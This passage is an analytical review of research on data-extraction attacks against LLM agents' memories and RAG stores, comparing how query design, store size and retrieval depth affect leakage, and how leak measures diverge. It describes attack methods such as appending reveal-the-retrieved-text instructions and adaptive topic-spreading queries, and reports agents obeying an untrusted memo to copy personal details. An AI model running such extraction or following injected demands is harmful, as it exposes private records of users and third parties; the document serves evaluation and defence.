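An attacker can compensate for a larger store by sending more queries. The paper tests this on the health agent, which here holds 200 records and searches them by edit distance. It compares the basic queries with those of an attacker who has worked out the search rule by experimenting with the agent. Since edit distance is sensitive to length, this attacker makes some queries much longer than others. The last row again gives the expected number of records reached with random retrieval.

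| Number of queries | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted, basic queries | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 63 |
| Extracted, queries of varied length | 18 | 41 | 55 | 65 | 72 |
| Expected with random retrieval | 37 | 66 | 91 | 111 | 127 |

The first ten basic queries extracted 26 records and the last ten added only four, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that growth does not slow down significantly as the number of queries rises. Some slowing is inevitable in a memory of fixed size, since each new query is more likely to return records the attacker already has.

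Still, 50 queries were enough to extract about a third of the memory. The leaked share of a large store therefore stays low only if the number of queries is limited. If each query retrieved four records at random, an attacker would need 35 queries to reach half of a 200-record store, 87 for 500 records and 867 for 5,000. The number of queries grows almost in proportion to the store's size, so a larger store slows a full extraction but doesn't prevent it.

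Varying the queries helped the attacker more when the agent used cosine similarity. The basic queries all mean nearly the same thing, so a search by meaning tends to match them to the same few records. The better-informed attacker adds a different subject to each query, such as a medical term for the health agent or a type of product for the shopping agent. With 50 queries and MiniLM, this raised the number of records extracted from the health agent from 24 to 58. Making the memory ten times larger raised the number only from 14 to 24 with 30 basic queries.

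The varied queries increased retrieval more than extraction. On the shopping agent with MiniLM, they retrieved 84 different records instead of 35, but extracted only 49 instead of 32. The paper suggests two reasons. The added subject may distract the agent from the request to reveal its records. Also, when queries overlap less, each failed query leaves more records unextracted, because no other query is likely to retrieve the same ones.

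The choice of search rule mattered about as much as the choice of queries. With basic queries and 200 records in memory, the health agent leaked 50 records under edit distance and 19 to 27 under cosine similarity. The shopping agent leaked 46 under edit distance and 20 to 26 under cosine similarity. The health agent also leaked more from a memory of 50 records with edit distance than from a memory of 500 with MiniLM or MPNet, so comparing memory sizes across different search rules can wrongly suggest that larger memories leak less.

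Cosine similarity can also leak more than edit distance. The researchers built an agent that answers exam questions, with a memory of 200 past questions. Thirty basic queries extracted 28 questions under edit distance and 27 under cosine similarity. These queries happened to vary in spelling and length, which suited edit distance. Queries adapted to each search rule extracted 46 questions under edit distance and 55 under cosine similarity. A search rule seems weak against an attacker who knows how to vary queries in the way that rule responds to.

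Huang and colleagues compared retrieval by edit distance with retrieval by counting shared words. On a shopping agent with 200 records, 30 queries extracted 57 records under edit distance and 43 under the word-counting rule. The difference was proportionally larger in a small test of a tool-using agent with five private documents. The attack retrieved all five at some point under edit distance but only two under the word-counting rule, so the other three could not leak under that rule, whatever the model did.

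### Five models, one result

Huang and colleagues also compared 100 and 200 records in a shopping agent, as they did in the health agent mentioned earlier. The attack again had 30 queries, and both agents used edit distance.

| Agent | Extracted from 100 | Extracted from 200 | Leaked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 45 | 55 | 45% → 27.5% |
| Shopping | 55 | 57 | 55% → 28.5% |

Doubling the shopping agent's memory gave the attacker only two more records. As in the earlier results, the number of records taken rose slightly, but their share of the memory fell sharply. Random retrieval would have reached about 60 records in the smaller memory and 73 in the larger, so different queries must have returned the same records much more often after the memory grew.

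Every query in this test revealed everything it retrieved, so the complete-leak rate and the any-leak rate were both 100% for both memory sizes. The counts were also identical for all five models (MiniMax-M2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek and GPT-4o). The search component selects the records before the model sees them, and it selected the same records each time, so models that reveal everything they receive must produce the same counts. The five results are therefore close to a single measurement repeated five times. The test shows how retrieval coverage changes with the size of the memory, but it gives very little evidence about whether a model's behavior changes.

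The paper's results for Qwen3.5-Plus also conflict. In the main test, the model revealed every record retrieved from the health agent's memory. In another test, which removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered, even the full attack extracted no records from the same model and agent. The paper does not explain the difference. The 100% leak rate may depend on details of the setup, at least for that model.

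A further test used stores of two to five documents. The attack had 60 retrieval slots, and the search component retrieved every document at least once. With the two MiniMax models, the attack extracted every document at every store size, so the number leaked rose from two to five. With the other three models, it rose from two to four.

These results are consistent with the memory experiments, where the number of leaked items grew much more slowly than the store. When an attack has many more result slots than the store has items, each new item is likely to leak too. When there are more items than slots, a new item that gets a slot mostly displaces an old one. A mailbox will almost always have more items than the attack has slots, unless the attacker can send thousands of queries.

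### Larger collections of documents

The memories in these experiments are tiny compared with a company's files. Evidence about larger stores comes mainly from studies of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using passages that a search finds in a collection of documents. A basic RAG system has no tools, but it retrieves text as an agent does and is open to the same kind of extraction attack.

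An early study, *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), attacked custom chatbots from OpenAI's GPT store. The attack succeeded on 25 of them, in fields including finance and medicine. The researchers also ran it on a Harry Potter chatbot, whose output they could compare with a public copy of the text, and on their own chatbot, WikiGPT. They sent only 100 questions because OpenAI limited daily use.

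With a limit like that, an attacker could get the same amount of text from a book as from a library, but it would be a much larger share of the book. In the RAG systems that the researchers built themselves, each question retrieved one passage of up to 256 tokens, so 100 questions could expose at most 25,600 tokens. This would be about a quarter of a 100,000-token book, but only about 1% of a collection of 25 such books.

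Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six attacks on four collections, ranging from 1,300 entries about Pokémon to 517,000 emails from the energy company Enron. One of their measures, the share of retrieval slots that brought in a distinct item, measures exposure rather than leakage.

Averaged over the four collections, this share ranged from 12% for the worst attack to 61% for the best. In the worst attack, a language model wrote a random sentence for each query, always from the same instructions. The sentences were fairly similar, so they kept retrieving the same items. In the best attack, each query targeted the kinds of content least like anything already retrieved. This worked well only if the attacker used the same embedding model as the system under attack, and an outsider may not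 know which model that is.

Qi and colleagues noticed that the existing attacks were designed to avoid items they had already retrieved, but not to keep the queries different from each other. Adding this requirement improved all six attacks. Coverage rose from 57% to 72% for one attack and from 25% to 36% for another, but only from 11.7% to 12.4% for the worst. These results are averages over all four collections, so they do not show whether the attacks covered the larger collections better or worse. However, the number of items an attacker reaches can differ fivefold between attacks on the same collections.

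The benchmark also shows that when two stores have the same contents, the one divided into more items does not necessarily leak more. Developers often cut long documents into overlapping chunks before storing them, which creates more items without adding information. On collections of medical conversations and Enron emails, Qi and colleagues found that attackers got less key private information per retrieved token from such chunks than from whole conversations or emails, because the chunks broke up passages and repeated some of the text. They got the most when the system stored each fact separately as a short statement linking two things, such as a patient and a diagnosis.

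### Near the ceiling

*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that comes much closer to the ceiling. It sends 250 queries to a RAG system that retrieves three chunks per query, giving it 750 slots. The collections were medical conversations, Enron emails and synthetic financial documents.

The attack uses each reply to estimate what is in the store. A small language model writes a natural-sounding question about a few topics, and the attack adds an instruction to reveal the retrieved text. It then extracts keywords from the reply, groups them into topics, and estimates how common each topic is in the store. The next question starts from a topic that seems common, but the attack gradually gives less weight to topics it has already used heavily. It chooses the remaining topics to be as different from each other as possible.

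When the attacker knew the general subject of the store, this method extracted between 574 and 711 different chunks, or 77% to 95% of the ceiling, depending on the collection and the model. By comparison, the basic attack on the health agent's memory reached 42% of its ceiling with 200 records. In a test on the medical conversations where the attacker did not know the subject in advance, it extracted 392 different chunks with random topics and 590 with spread-out topics.

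Other attacks did worse with the same number of queries. On the medical conversations, with Llama 2 as the model, five earlier attacks extracted between 103 and 445 different chunks, compared with 574 for the new attack. The method from *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* extracted 208. The store and the model were the same in every case, so the differences came from the queries.

Lyu and colleagues also tested how much better their attack would do if it were given the true distribution of topics in the store. It improved only a little. On the medical conversations, the attack's own estimate was already close to the true distribution by about the twentieth query. An attacker therefore does not need inside knowledge to cover a large store efficiently. Writing all 250 queries with the commercial model GPT-4o mini would cost about two cents, so any practical limit on the number of queries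 would probably have to come from the system under attack.

The exact counts may be unreliable. Lyu and colleagues report totals, including repeats, as high as 1,714 chunks, but 250 queries that retrieve three chunks each can return at most 750, even with repeats. They must therefore be counting chunks in some way that does not match the retrieval slots. The counts of different chunks all stay below 750, and the large gaps between attacks probably do not depend on this problem, but the percentages of the ceiling could be wrong.

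The researchers did not vary the size of the store or report how much of each collection they loaded. The full medical dataset has 200,000 conversations. If the store held all of them, the 636 chunks that the attack extracted with ChatGPT-4 would come from at most 0.3% of them.

Under the random-retrieval formula, the size of the store barely affects the leaked count at this scale. If 250 queries each retrieved three items at random from a store of 200,000, they would reach about 749 different items on average, out of a possible 750. A store ten times as large could add only one more. If an attack on a store of this size leaks far fewer than 750 items, its queries must be retrieving many of the same items, or the model must not be revealing everything it retrieves.

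A larger store could still help an attacker who cares about what the records contain. When Lyu and colleagues' attack targeted personal details, it found between 1,011 and 1,413 in the financial documents, roughly two per chunk, and fewer than one per chunk in the medical conversations. A mailbox with 50 messages may contain no passwords, while one with 50,000 probably contains several, and a search for passwords will bring those messages to the top. Similarly, an attacker who knows a patient's name can write a query that closely matches her record, so the other records offer her little protection, however many there are. None of these experiments tests how the size of the store affects the chance of extracting one particular record, the risk that matters most for many victims.

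## Why can one measure of leakage rise while another falls?

An agent with more private items in its context has more chances to leak at least one, even if each item has become less likely to leak. It is less likely to leak all of them, because a complete leak has to include every additional item. The any-leak rate can therefore rise while the leaked share and the complete-leak rate fall. Simple probability, which treats leaks as independent, predicts much of this pattern. Experiments depart from that prediction in both directions because leaks within one task are often related.

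### One probability, four measures

Suppose the context holds $N$ private items, and each leaks with probability $p$, independently of the others. Averaged over many trials, the measures are

$$\text{leaked share} = p \qquad\qquad \text{leaked count} = pN$$

$$\text{any-leak rate} = 1-(1-p)^N \qquad\qquad \text{complete-leak rate} = p^N$$

In the any-leak formula, $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that all $N$ items stay private.

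Suppose the assistant that writes letters to a landlord runs a search that returns one, four or twelve private messages that the landlord should not learn about. Suppose also that the assistant becomes more selective as the number of messages grows, so that $p$ falls from 20% to 12% to 6%. These numbers are invented.

| Private messages in the context | 1 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked share | 20% | 12% | 6% |
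| Leaked count per letter | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Any-leak rate | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| Complete-leak rate | 20% | 0.02% | almost 0 |

With one message, the share, the any-leak rate and the complete-leak rate are equal. With twelve, the share is less than a third of what it was, but more than half the letters disclose something. This is better for a hospital whose message is among the twelve, because that message now leaks in 6% of letters instead of 20%, but worse for the assistant's owner, who is now more likely than not to send the landlord something she shouldn't.

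The assistant would have to improve much more to keep the any-leak rate at 20%. With twelve messages, $p$ would have to fall to about 1.8%, less than a tenth of its starting value. When $p$ is small, the any-leak rate is close to $1-e^{-pN}$, so it depends almost entirely on the expected count, $pN$. The any-leak rate therefore rises whenever $p$ falls by a smaller factor than $N$ grows.

The complete-leak rate falls as the number of items grows, even if the agent does not improve. An agent that independently has a 90% chance of leaking each item leaks everything 90% of the time with one item, 66% with four and 28% with twelve. A falling complete-leak rate is therefore weak evidence of better protection unless the number of items stays the same.

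### More entries in an office task

*CI-Work* reports an experiment close to this example. Each of its 125 cases has a sender, a recipient and a task. In one, a manager asks the agent to send an engineer a summary of the problems with his recent code. The manager's email, chat and notes cover those problems, but they also mention that she has considered delaying his promotion.

People wrote 25 of the task outlines and produced the other 100 with help from a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 then wrote the entries for each case, some essential to the task and some unsuitable for the recipient. It sorted the entries again without access to the intended labels and rewrote any whose new label didn't match the intended one. During the test, it also simulated the office software by turning each entry into a full email or meeting transcript, sometimes adding harmless material around the sensitive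 part.

The user's request is ordinary, so the violation rate here is the chance that an honest request leads to a leak. In the standard version, with four sensitive and four essential entries, GPT-5 leaked 11.2% of the sensitive entries and leaked at least one in 27.8% of cases. It passed on 93.0% of the essential entries. The researchers then varied the number of sensitive entries from one to twelve, with an equal number of essential ones. As the number grew, the violation rate rose steadily, the share of sensitive entries leaked fell, and the agent passed on much less of the essential information.

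With one sensitive entry, the leaked share and the violation rate must be equal. If the standard results also hold for the four-entry point in this test, the share fell to 11.2% by four entries while the violation rate rose to 27.8%, so both must have started between those two figures. The average number of leaked entries per case would therefore have grown from less than 0.28 to about 0.45. Beyond four entries, the direction of the two rates does not determine whether that number kept growing.

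*CI-Work* attributes the rise in violations to interference, meaning that a crowded context makes it harder for the model to follow privacy norms. That may be true, but more opportunities to leak are enough to produce a rise. In the invented example, the assistant's any-leak rate went from 20% to 52% as the number of messages grew, even though it handled each message more carefully.

The formulas take $p$ as given, so they don't explain why the leaked share falls. *CI-Work* calls the fall a dilution effect. The agent may pay less attention to each entry in a long context, or it may leave more out when it has to fit a lot of material into one message. GPT-5 passed on a smaller share of both the sensitive and the essential entries, which suggests something of this kind. If it had become better at telling them apart, it would have leaked less and still passed on the essential ones.

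The design also makes it hard to tell which change was responsible. With twelve essential entries, the message has twelve points to cover instead of one, and the total amount of text grows too. Connecting a larger mailbox to an assistant doesn't make the task bigger, because the rent letter needs the same few facts whether the mailbox holds 200 messages or 2,000. To imitate that, an experiment would have to keep the essential entries fixed and add only sensitive ones.

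The reported leakage rates are probably too low. Three office workers checked a sample of the judge model's decisions about which entries had leaked, and the judge agreed with their majority view 88% of the time. Of the 43 disagreements, 38 were leaks the workers saw and the judge missed. Missed leaks lower both the leaked share and the violation rate, so they would not create opposite trends alone. But if the judge misses leaks more often when it has to check a long message against many entries, part of the fall in the leaked share could be a measurement error. *CI-Work* does not report the judge's accuracy by number of entries.

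### Longer entries

A companion test on GPT-5 varied the length of the entries in five steps, from very short to very long. Longer entries raised the leaked share and the violation rate, and the agent also passed on more of the essential information.

These measures moved together, as expected from the formulas when the number of items is fixed. If $N$ stays at four, only $p$ can change, and a higher $p$ raises the share, the count, the any-leak rate and the complete-leak rate. Likewise, an instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered both the leaked share and violations in the standard cases. The measures can move in opposite directions only if the number of items or the correlation between leaks changes.

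The length test and the number test both gave the model more text, but the leaked share rose in one and fell in the other. So the total amount of text cannot fully explain dilution. Whether the text consists of many separate items or a few detailed ones also seems to matter, although the two tests may not have covered the same range of total lengths.

One reason longer entries leak more may be that each entry counts as one item, however long it is. Its chance of leaking can therefore rise even if each fact in it is no more likely to leak than before. This is compatible with the explanation in *CI-Work* that richer detail gives the model more to work with and more to disclose.

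### When leaks come together

The formulas assume that one leak makes another no more likely. The standard results for GPT-5 provide a check on this. If it leaked each of the four sensitive entries independently with probability 11.2%, the violation rate would be

$$1-(1-0.112)^4 \approx 37.8\%$$

GPT-5 leaked at least one sensitive entry in 27.8% of cases. In round numbers, it leaked 56 of 500 sensitive entries, from 35 of the 125 cases. If the leaks had been independent, they would have been spread over about 47 cases. They were clustered, meaning that a case with one leak was more likely than usual to have another.

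A formula that does not assume independence makes the effect of clustering clearer:

$$\text{any-leak rate} = \frac{\text{leaked share} \times N}{\text{average number of items leaked in a trial with a leak}}$$

For GPT-5, the numerator is $0.112 \times 4 = 0.45$ and the denominator is 1.6. The any-leak rate would have been 45% if each leaking case had leaked exactly one entry, and 11.2%, the same as the leaked share, if each had leaked all four. So a given leaked share is compatible with a range of any-leak rates, and assuming that entries leak independently gives only one value in that range.

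Clustering can arise because some cases are harder than others. If an agent never leaks in 60% of cases, and leaks each entry independently with probability 28% in the other 40%, the overall share is again 11.2% and the any-leak rate is 29%, close to the actual figure. Clustering can also arise within a case, for example when an agent pastes in a whole email thread and discloses every sensitive fact in it at once.

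The kind of recipient accounts for little of the clustering, even though GPT-5's leaked share was much lower in messages to outsiders (4.2%) than in messages to peers (18.1%), the two extremes. Applying the independence formula separately to each of the five kinds of recipient and averaging the results gives 36.6%, barely lower than 37.8%. Most of the clustering must therefore come from differences between cases with the same kind of recipient, or from decisions that affect several entries at once.

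Clustering makes it risky to predict the any-leak rate for a larger number of entries. In the example where 60% of cases never leak, going from four entries to twelve raises the any-leak rate from 29% to 39%, and adding more entries can't raise it above 40%. Using only the leaked share of 11.2% and assuming that entries leak independently, one would predict 76% for twelve entries.

All nine models in *CI-Work*'s main test had fewer violations than they would have had if each entry leaked independently. Grok-3 leaked 26.7% of the sensitive entries, which would give a violation rate of 71% under independence, but its actual rate was 51%. Clustering can also change which of two models looks better. GPT-5 had violations in 27.8% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 25.9%, but GPT-5 leaked a smaller share of the entries, 11.2% against 12.1%. These gaps are only a few cases and entries, so they do not show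 that either model is safer.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, found much stronger clustering. They gave an agent a made-up person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to prepare the input for a tool that drafts product offers. In most sessions, a memo from an untrusted source pressured the agent to include the four details, for instance by calling them mandatory for compliance. The researchers treated the details as off limits for this purpose, and in three-quarters of the sessions the agent was told to limit or avoid sharing them. They tested five models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, with 24 sessions per model.

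The agents included at least one detail in 60 of the 120 sessions. They copied 195 of the 480 details, or 41%, an average of 3.25 out of four in each session that leaked. If they had copied each detail independently at that rate, 88% of sessions would have leaked at least one, but only 50% did. Eleven replies contained no tool input that the researchers' software could read, and the researchers counted them as sessions without a leak. The researchers intercepted the tool inputs before anything ran, so the results show what the agents tried to send.

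Some of this clustering comes from combining very different sessions. Both DeepSeek models leaked in every session without a visible privacy instruction and in none with the strictest instruction. Pooling these sessions produces clustering even if leaks within each kind of session are unrelated. The memo probably contributed too, because its stronger versions contained a demand for all the details together, and an agent that complied would leak several at once.

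Attackers who ask for whole records produce a similar pattern. In *SwarmLeak*, a single attacker got GPT-OSS 120B to leak 38% of five protected fields on average, and at least one field in 59% of runs. If the fields had leaked independently, at least one would have leaked in 91% of runs.

When the same share of private data leaks overall, leaks concentrated in fewer sessions affect fewer people but reveal more about each of them. The any-leak rate does not measure this greater harm to each person. Dong and colleagues' agents leaked nothing in half of the sessions, but when they did leak, they typically gave away most of the profile.

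### From two documents to five

The measures can diverge even when the number of items in the context stays the same, as Huang and colleagues' test on stores of two to five documents shows. Their extraction efficiencies imply that the system retrieved two documents per query throughout. They ran the 30 attack queries three times for each store.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the complete-leak rate and the second is the any-leak rate, both in percent.

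| Model | 2 documents | 3 documents | 4 documents | 5 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 51 / 86 | 34 / 89 | 24 / 89 | 23 / 97 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52 / 92 | 37 / 93 | 23 / 98 | 24 / 98 |
| DeepSeek | 20 / 80 | 20 / 60 | 0 / 60 | 0 / 80 |
| GPT-4o | 6 / 48 | 1 / 42 | 2 / 62 | 0 / 80 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0 / 40 | 0 / 41 | 0 / 80 | 0 / 80 |

MiniMax-M2.5's complete-leak rate fell by more than half while its any-leak rate rose from 86% to 97%. MiniMax-M2.7's rates changed in almost the same way. The other three models started with few or no complete leaks. DeepSeek's any-leak rate fell and then recovered. GPT-4o's fell slightly before rising well above its starting point, and Qwen's doubled between three documents and four.

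The formula $p^N$ cannot explain the fall for the MiniMax models, because $N$ was two in every test. When the system retrieves two documents, the average share of them that leaks per query is exactly halfway between the complete-leak rate and the any-leak rate, as long as the agent reveals only what it has retrieved. For MiniMax-M2.5, that share fell modestly, from 68% with two documents available to 60% with five. The main change was that the agent revealed exactly one of the two retrieved documents more often, in 73% of queries rather than 34%. It revealed both documents less often, and also neither document less often.

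These leaks became negatively correlated, meaning the agent was less likely to reveal one document if it revealed the other. If the leaks were independent, a share of 60% would give a complete-leak rate of 36% and an any-leak rate of 84%. The actual rates were 23% and 97%.

The wording of the queries probably accounts for this. The document queries that Huang and colleagues print each ask for the secret in one named document. An agent that does what the attacker asks reveals one secret and leaves out the other, which counts as an any-leak but not a complete leak. If the same queries were used for every store size, many of them would have named documents that were missing from the smallest store. With no clear target, the agent might have answered with both documents or with neither. As documents were added, more of the queries would have matched one.

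Another test by Huang and colleagues supports the first part of this explanation. With five documents, they compared these queries with a cruder request for everything the system had retrieved. The cruder request raised the complete-leak rate from 20% to 95% for MiniMax-M2.7, from 0% to 92% for GPT-4o, and from 0% to 100% for Qwen. The rates in the last column of the table are therefore low because the attacker mostly had not asked for the second document, not because the models were protecting it.

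The fall in complete leaks did not protect the store either, since the MiniMax agents still revealed every document over the whole attack. An attacker who can send 30 queries gains little from a complete leak when they can extract everything in the store one secret at a time.

Five documents are too few to establish how leakage changes with the size of a store. Each added document is a large part of the whole, so its contents may matter more than the increase in number. DeepSeek revealed both documents in the smallest store, but only two when the store held three. The model may have protected the third document, or the queries may have happened not to cover it.

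The rates also vary considerably by chance. Huang and colleagues tested MiniMax-M2.5 four separate times with five documents and a depth of two, and its complete-leak rate ranged from 17% to 23%. The difference between four and five documents in the table is therefore too small to mean anything, but the fall from 51% is much larger than this variation. Complete leaks can thus become rarer while partial leaks become more common, even when the model doesn't see more documents at once. This result can't be used to predict the rates in a mailbox of 2,000 messages.

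### Fetching more per query

Raising the retrieval depth does increase the number of items in the context. Huang and colleagues tried depths of one, two and four on the same five-document system and on an agent that leaks through its tools. The table again gives complete-leak and any-leak rates in percent.

| Model | Documents, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | Tools, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
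| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94 / 94 | 20 / 91 | 6 / 100 | 73 / 73 | 23 / 24 | 21 / 21 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 98 / 98 | 28 / 99 | 2 / 99 | 36 / 36 | 22 / 22 | 8 / 8 |
| DeepSeek | 80 / 80 | 0 / 80 | 0 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-4o | 80 / 80 | 0 / 80 | 0 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 40 / 100 | 39 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 80 / 80 | 0 / 80 | 0 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

In the document tests, the complete-leak rate of three models dropped from 80% to zero when the depth went from one to two. Their any-leak rate stayed at 80%, and the attacker got the same four documents over the whole attack at every depth. The complete-leak rate can fall even when the models reveal just as much, because an answer that reveals one document counts as a complete leak at a depth of one but only a partial leak at a depth of two.

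Huang and colleagues correctly conclude that greater exposure does not steadily increase complete extraction. But complete leaks should be expected to fall as the depth rises, because the agent has to reveal more for a leak to count as complete. The surprising results are the 100% rates for DeepSeek and Qwen in the tool tests, where both agents revealed everything regardless of how much the system retrieved.

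In the tool tests, however, the MiniMax agents' any-leak and complete-leak rates both fell. The any-leak rate dropped from 73% to 21% for one model and from 36% to 8% for the other. The two rates were almost equal at every depth, so the agents nearly always revealed either everything or nothing. An agent that refuses the whole request once it detects secrets would produce this pattern, and it may detect them more readily when there are more of them. Huang and colleagues print one reply from the tool tests in which the agent reports that it retrieved some records and redacted their secret values, but they do not say how often this happened or whether it became more common at greater depths.

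The attacker still got more documents from these two agents with deeper retrieval. At a depth of one, the search returned only three of the five documents, and both agents eventually leaked all three. At a depth of four, it returned all five, and the average number leaked rose to 5.0 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 4.3 for MiniMax-M2.7. Each query's chance of working fell by more than two-thirds, but 30 attempts were enough for the attacker to get more documents overall.

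These tool results are less reliable than the document results. In the main experiment, with five documents and a depth of two, Qwen's any-leak rate was 31% through tool arguments and 40% through results the tool echoed back. In the depth test, the rate was 100% at the same depth. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The direction of change within one test is probably more informative than the rates.

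### Deeper retrieval from a larger memory

A test on a store of five documents cannot measure how much an attacker gains from deeper retrieval, because the attacker soon has all five. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* tests depths from one to five on its health-records and shopping agents, again with 200 records in memory and 30 queries.

| Records fetched per query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
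|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: different records retrieved | 21 | 34 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Health: records leaked | 8 | 27 | 39 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: leaked share of those retrieved | 38% | 79% | 87% | 91% | 91% |
| Shopping: different records retrieved | 11 | 23 | 27 | 36 | 39 |
| Shopping: records leaked | 11 | 23 | 26 | 28 | 32 |
| Shopping: leaked share of those retrieved | 100% | 100% | 96% | 78% | 82% |

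The number of leaked records rose at every step for both agents. The share of retrieved records that leaked rose for the health agent but fell overall for the shopping agent.

The health agent's starting point was low because its standing instructions contained fixed examples, and at a depth of one the agent sometimes output those instead of the retrieved record. The rise from 38% to 79% therefore does not show that the model became less careful with more records in its context.

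The shopping agent comes closer to dilution. It leaked everything it retrieved at one and two records per query. Going from three records per query to four brought nine more records into the context over the whole attack, but only two more leaked. The paper's explanation is that getting the agent to output the entire retrieved set becomes harder as the set grows. A long list may also fit less easily into a shopping action than into the health agent's text output. The share of retrieved records that leaked rose slightly at five records per query, and each figure comes from a single set of 30 queries, so it is uncertain exactly where the gap between retrieved and leaked records opens.

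Huang and colleagues repeated the depth test on their own versions of the two agents and found no such gap. With all five models, every query leaked everything it retrieved. The health agent leaked 34, 55 and 68 records at depths of two, four and six, and the shopping agent leaked 25, 57 and 83 at depths of one, three and five. The any-leak and complete-leak rates stayed at 100% at every depth, so neither reflected the more than threefold increase in records leaked by the shopping agent.

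Extraction efficiency fell in the same tests, from 0.57 to 0.38 for the health agent and from 0.83 to 0.55 for the shopping agent. It fell because the number of retrieval slots grew faster than the number of different records in them, not because the agents became safer. The fifth-best match for one query is often the second-best match for another, so some of the additional slots return records that the attacker already has.

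Even with this overlap, depth had a large effect compared with the size of the memory. In the tests with 200 records, raising the health agent's depth from two to five increased the number of leaked records from 27 to 59, a factor of 2.2. Making its memory ten times larger at a fixed depth increased the number by a factor of only 1.9. A greater depth gives the attacker more retrieval slots, while a larger memory does not.

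## How does a longer context change what a model discloses?

Fetching more items per query gives the model a longer text to read, which can reduce or increase leakage. The model is unlikely to disclose a private detail that it misses. But if it finds the detail and misses the reason to withhold it, it may disclose something it would have withheld when reading a shorter text.

Suppose the assistant writing to the landlord has forty messages in its context instead of four. If it misses the hospital's message, the landlord learns nothing about the biopsy. If it finds that message but misses the one where the user says she has told nobody about her health, it may mention the biopsy in the letter.

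A common explanation for why models overlook things in long texts is attention dilution. It could produce either effect.

### How attention works

A language model looks things up in its context through a mechanism called attention. The model gives every token a key, a list of numbers representing what the token has to offer, and a value, a list holding the content it can pass on. When the model is about to write the next word, it forms a query, which represents what it is looking for. Comparing the query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each token gives a score, $s_i = q^\top k_i$. The model then converts the scores into weights and uses them to average the values:

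$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_j)} \qquad\qquad h = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i v_i$$

The weights add up to one, so more weight on one of the $n$ tokens in the context leaves less for the others. A model computes these weights many times for each word it writes, in components called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

Suppose the owner's remark that nobody knows about her health takes up ten tokens of the context. Each has an attention score 4.6 higher than each token outside the remark, which gives it about 100 times the weight. Together, the ten tokens receive 50% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, 9% in one of 10,000, and only 1% in one of 100,000, although the remark and its scores are the same.

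### The dilution theorem

Gu (2026), in *Long Context, Less Focus*, proves a general version of this. Let $R$ be the set of tokens that matter for a task, and suppose their number stays fixed while the context grows. If the scores of the relevant tokens are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and those of the irrelevant tokens are independent draws from another, then under mild conditions

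$$\sum_{i \in R}\alpha_i = \mathcal{O}_p\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With high probability, the relevant tokens' share of attention stays below some constant divided by $n$. This is because the relevant tokens contribute a fixed number of terms to the sum in the denominator, while the total from the irrelevant tokens grows in proportion to $n$. The bound holds even if relevant tokens score much higher on average.

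Gu notes an exception for later text, which cannot dilute a token's attention because a model processes text from left to right and each token attends only to the text up to that point. This exception rarely applies when an agent composes a message, because the agent usually writes its answer after everything has entered the context.

A corollary extends the theorem from attention to the model's answer. If the answer depends on the context only through $h$, then changing the relevant tokens affects it less and less as the context grows. Gu presents this as an explanation for failures of privacy, but taken literally it would also prevent leaks, because a secret that has no effect on the output cannot be recovered from it. If the relevant tokens are the owner's remark about secrecy, the corollary implies that the remark will eventually have no effect on the letter, but the same holds for the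 hospital's message if the relevant tokens are the biopsy result.

The theorem does not determine which of these fades first, but I suspect it is often the reason for secrecy. An assistant looking for reasons the rent is late will form queries that match an illness or a delayed salary, but those queries may not match a remark about which people know which facts.

### How trained models find details

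The theorem describes a single attention head whose scores follow fixed distributions, but trained models work differently. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified a small set of heads that find details in long texts. Disabling the most important ones in a version of Llama 2 made the model much worse at finding one sentence in a long document, while disabling random other heads made no difference. According to *DySCO* (2026), such heads make up less than 5% of the total and concentrate their attention on the text the model is copying. Attention averaged over all heads could therefore be heavily diluted while the few heads that matter for copying a phone number still work.

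The assumption of fixed score distributions matters too. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) gives a related bound for a single target token. If $d$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ of the target, the target's weight is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + d\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

The target's lead over the other tokens has to grow with the logarithm of the context length to guarantee it a fixed share of attention in the worst case. In the example with ten tokens, keeping half of the attention would take a lead of 4.6 at 1,000 tokens and 9.2 at 100,000, so the lead only has to double when the context becomes 100 times longer. Gu's theorem assumes that the scores do not adapt to length, which rules out this growth. *AdaRoPE* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that a few tokens dominate the scores, and concludes that a retrieval head's output stays stable as the context grows.

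The bound also suggests that a message resembling the target competes with it far more than an unrelated one does. Search components return the closest matches to a query, so the extra messages from deeper retrieval may be particularly distracting.

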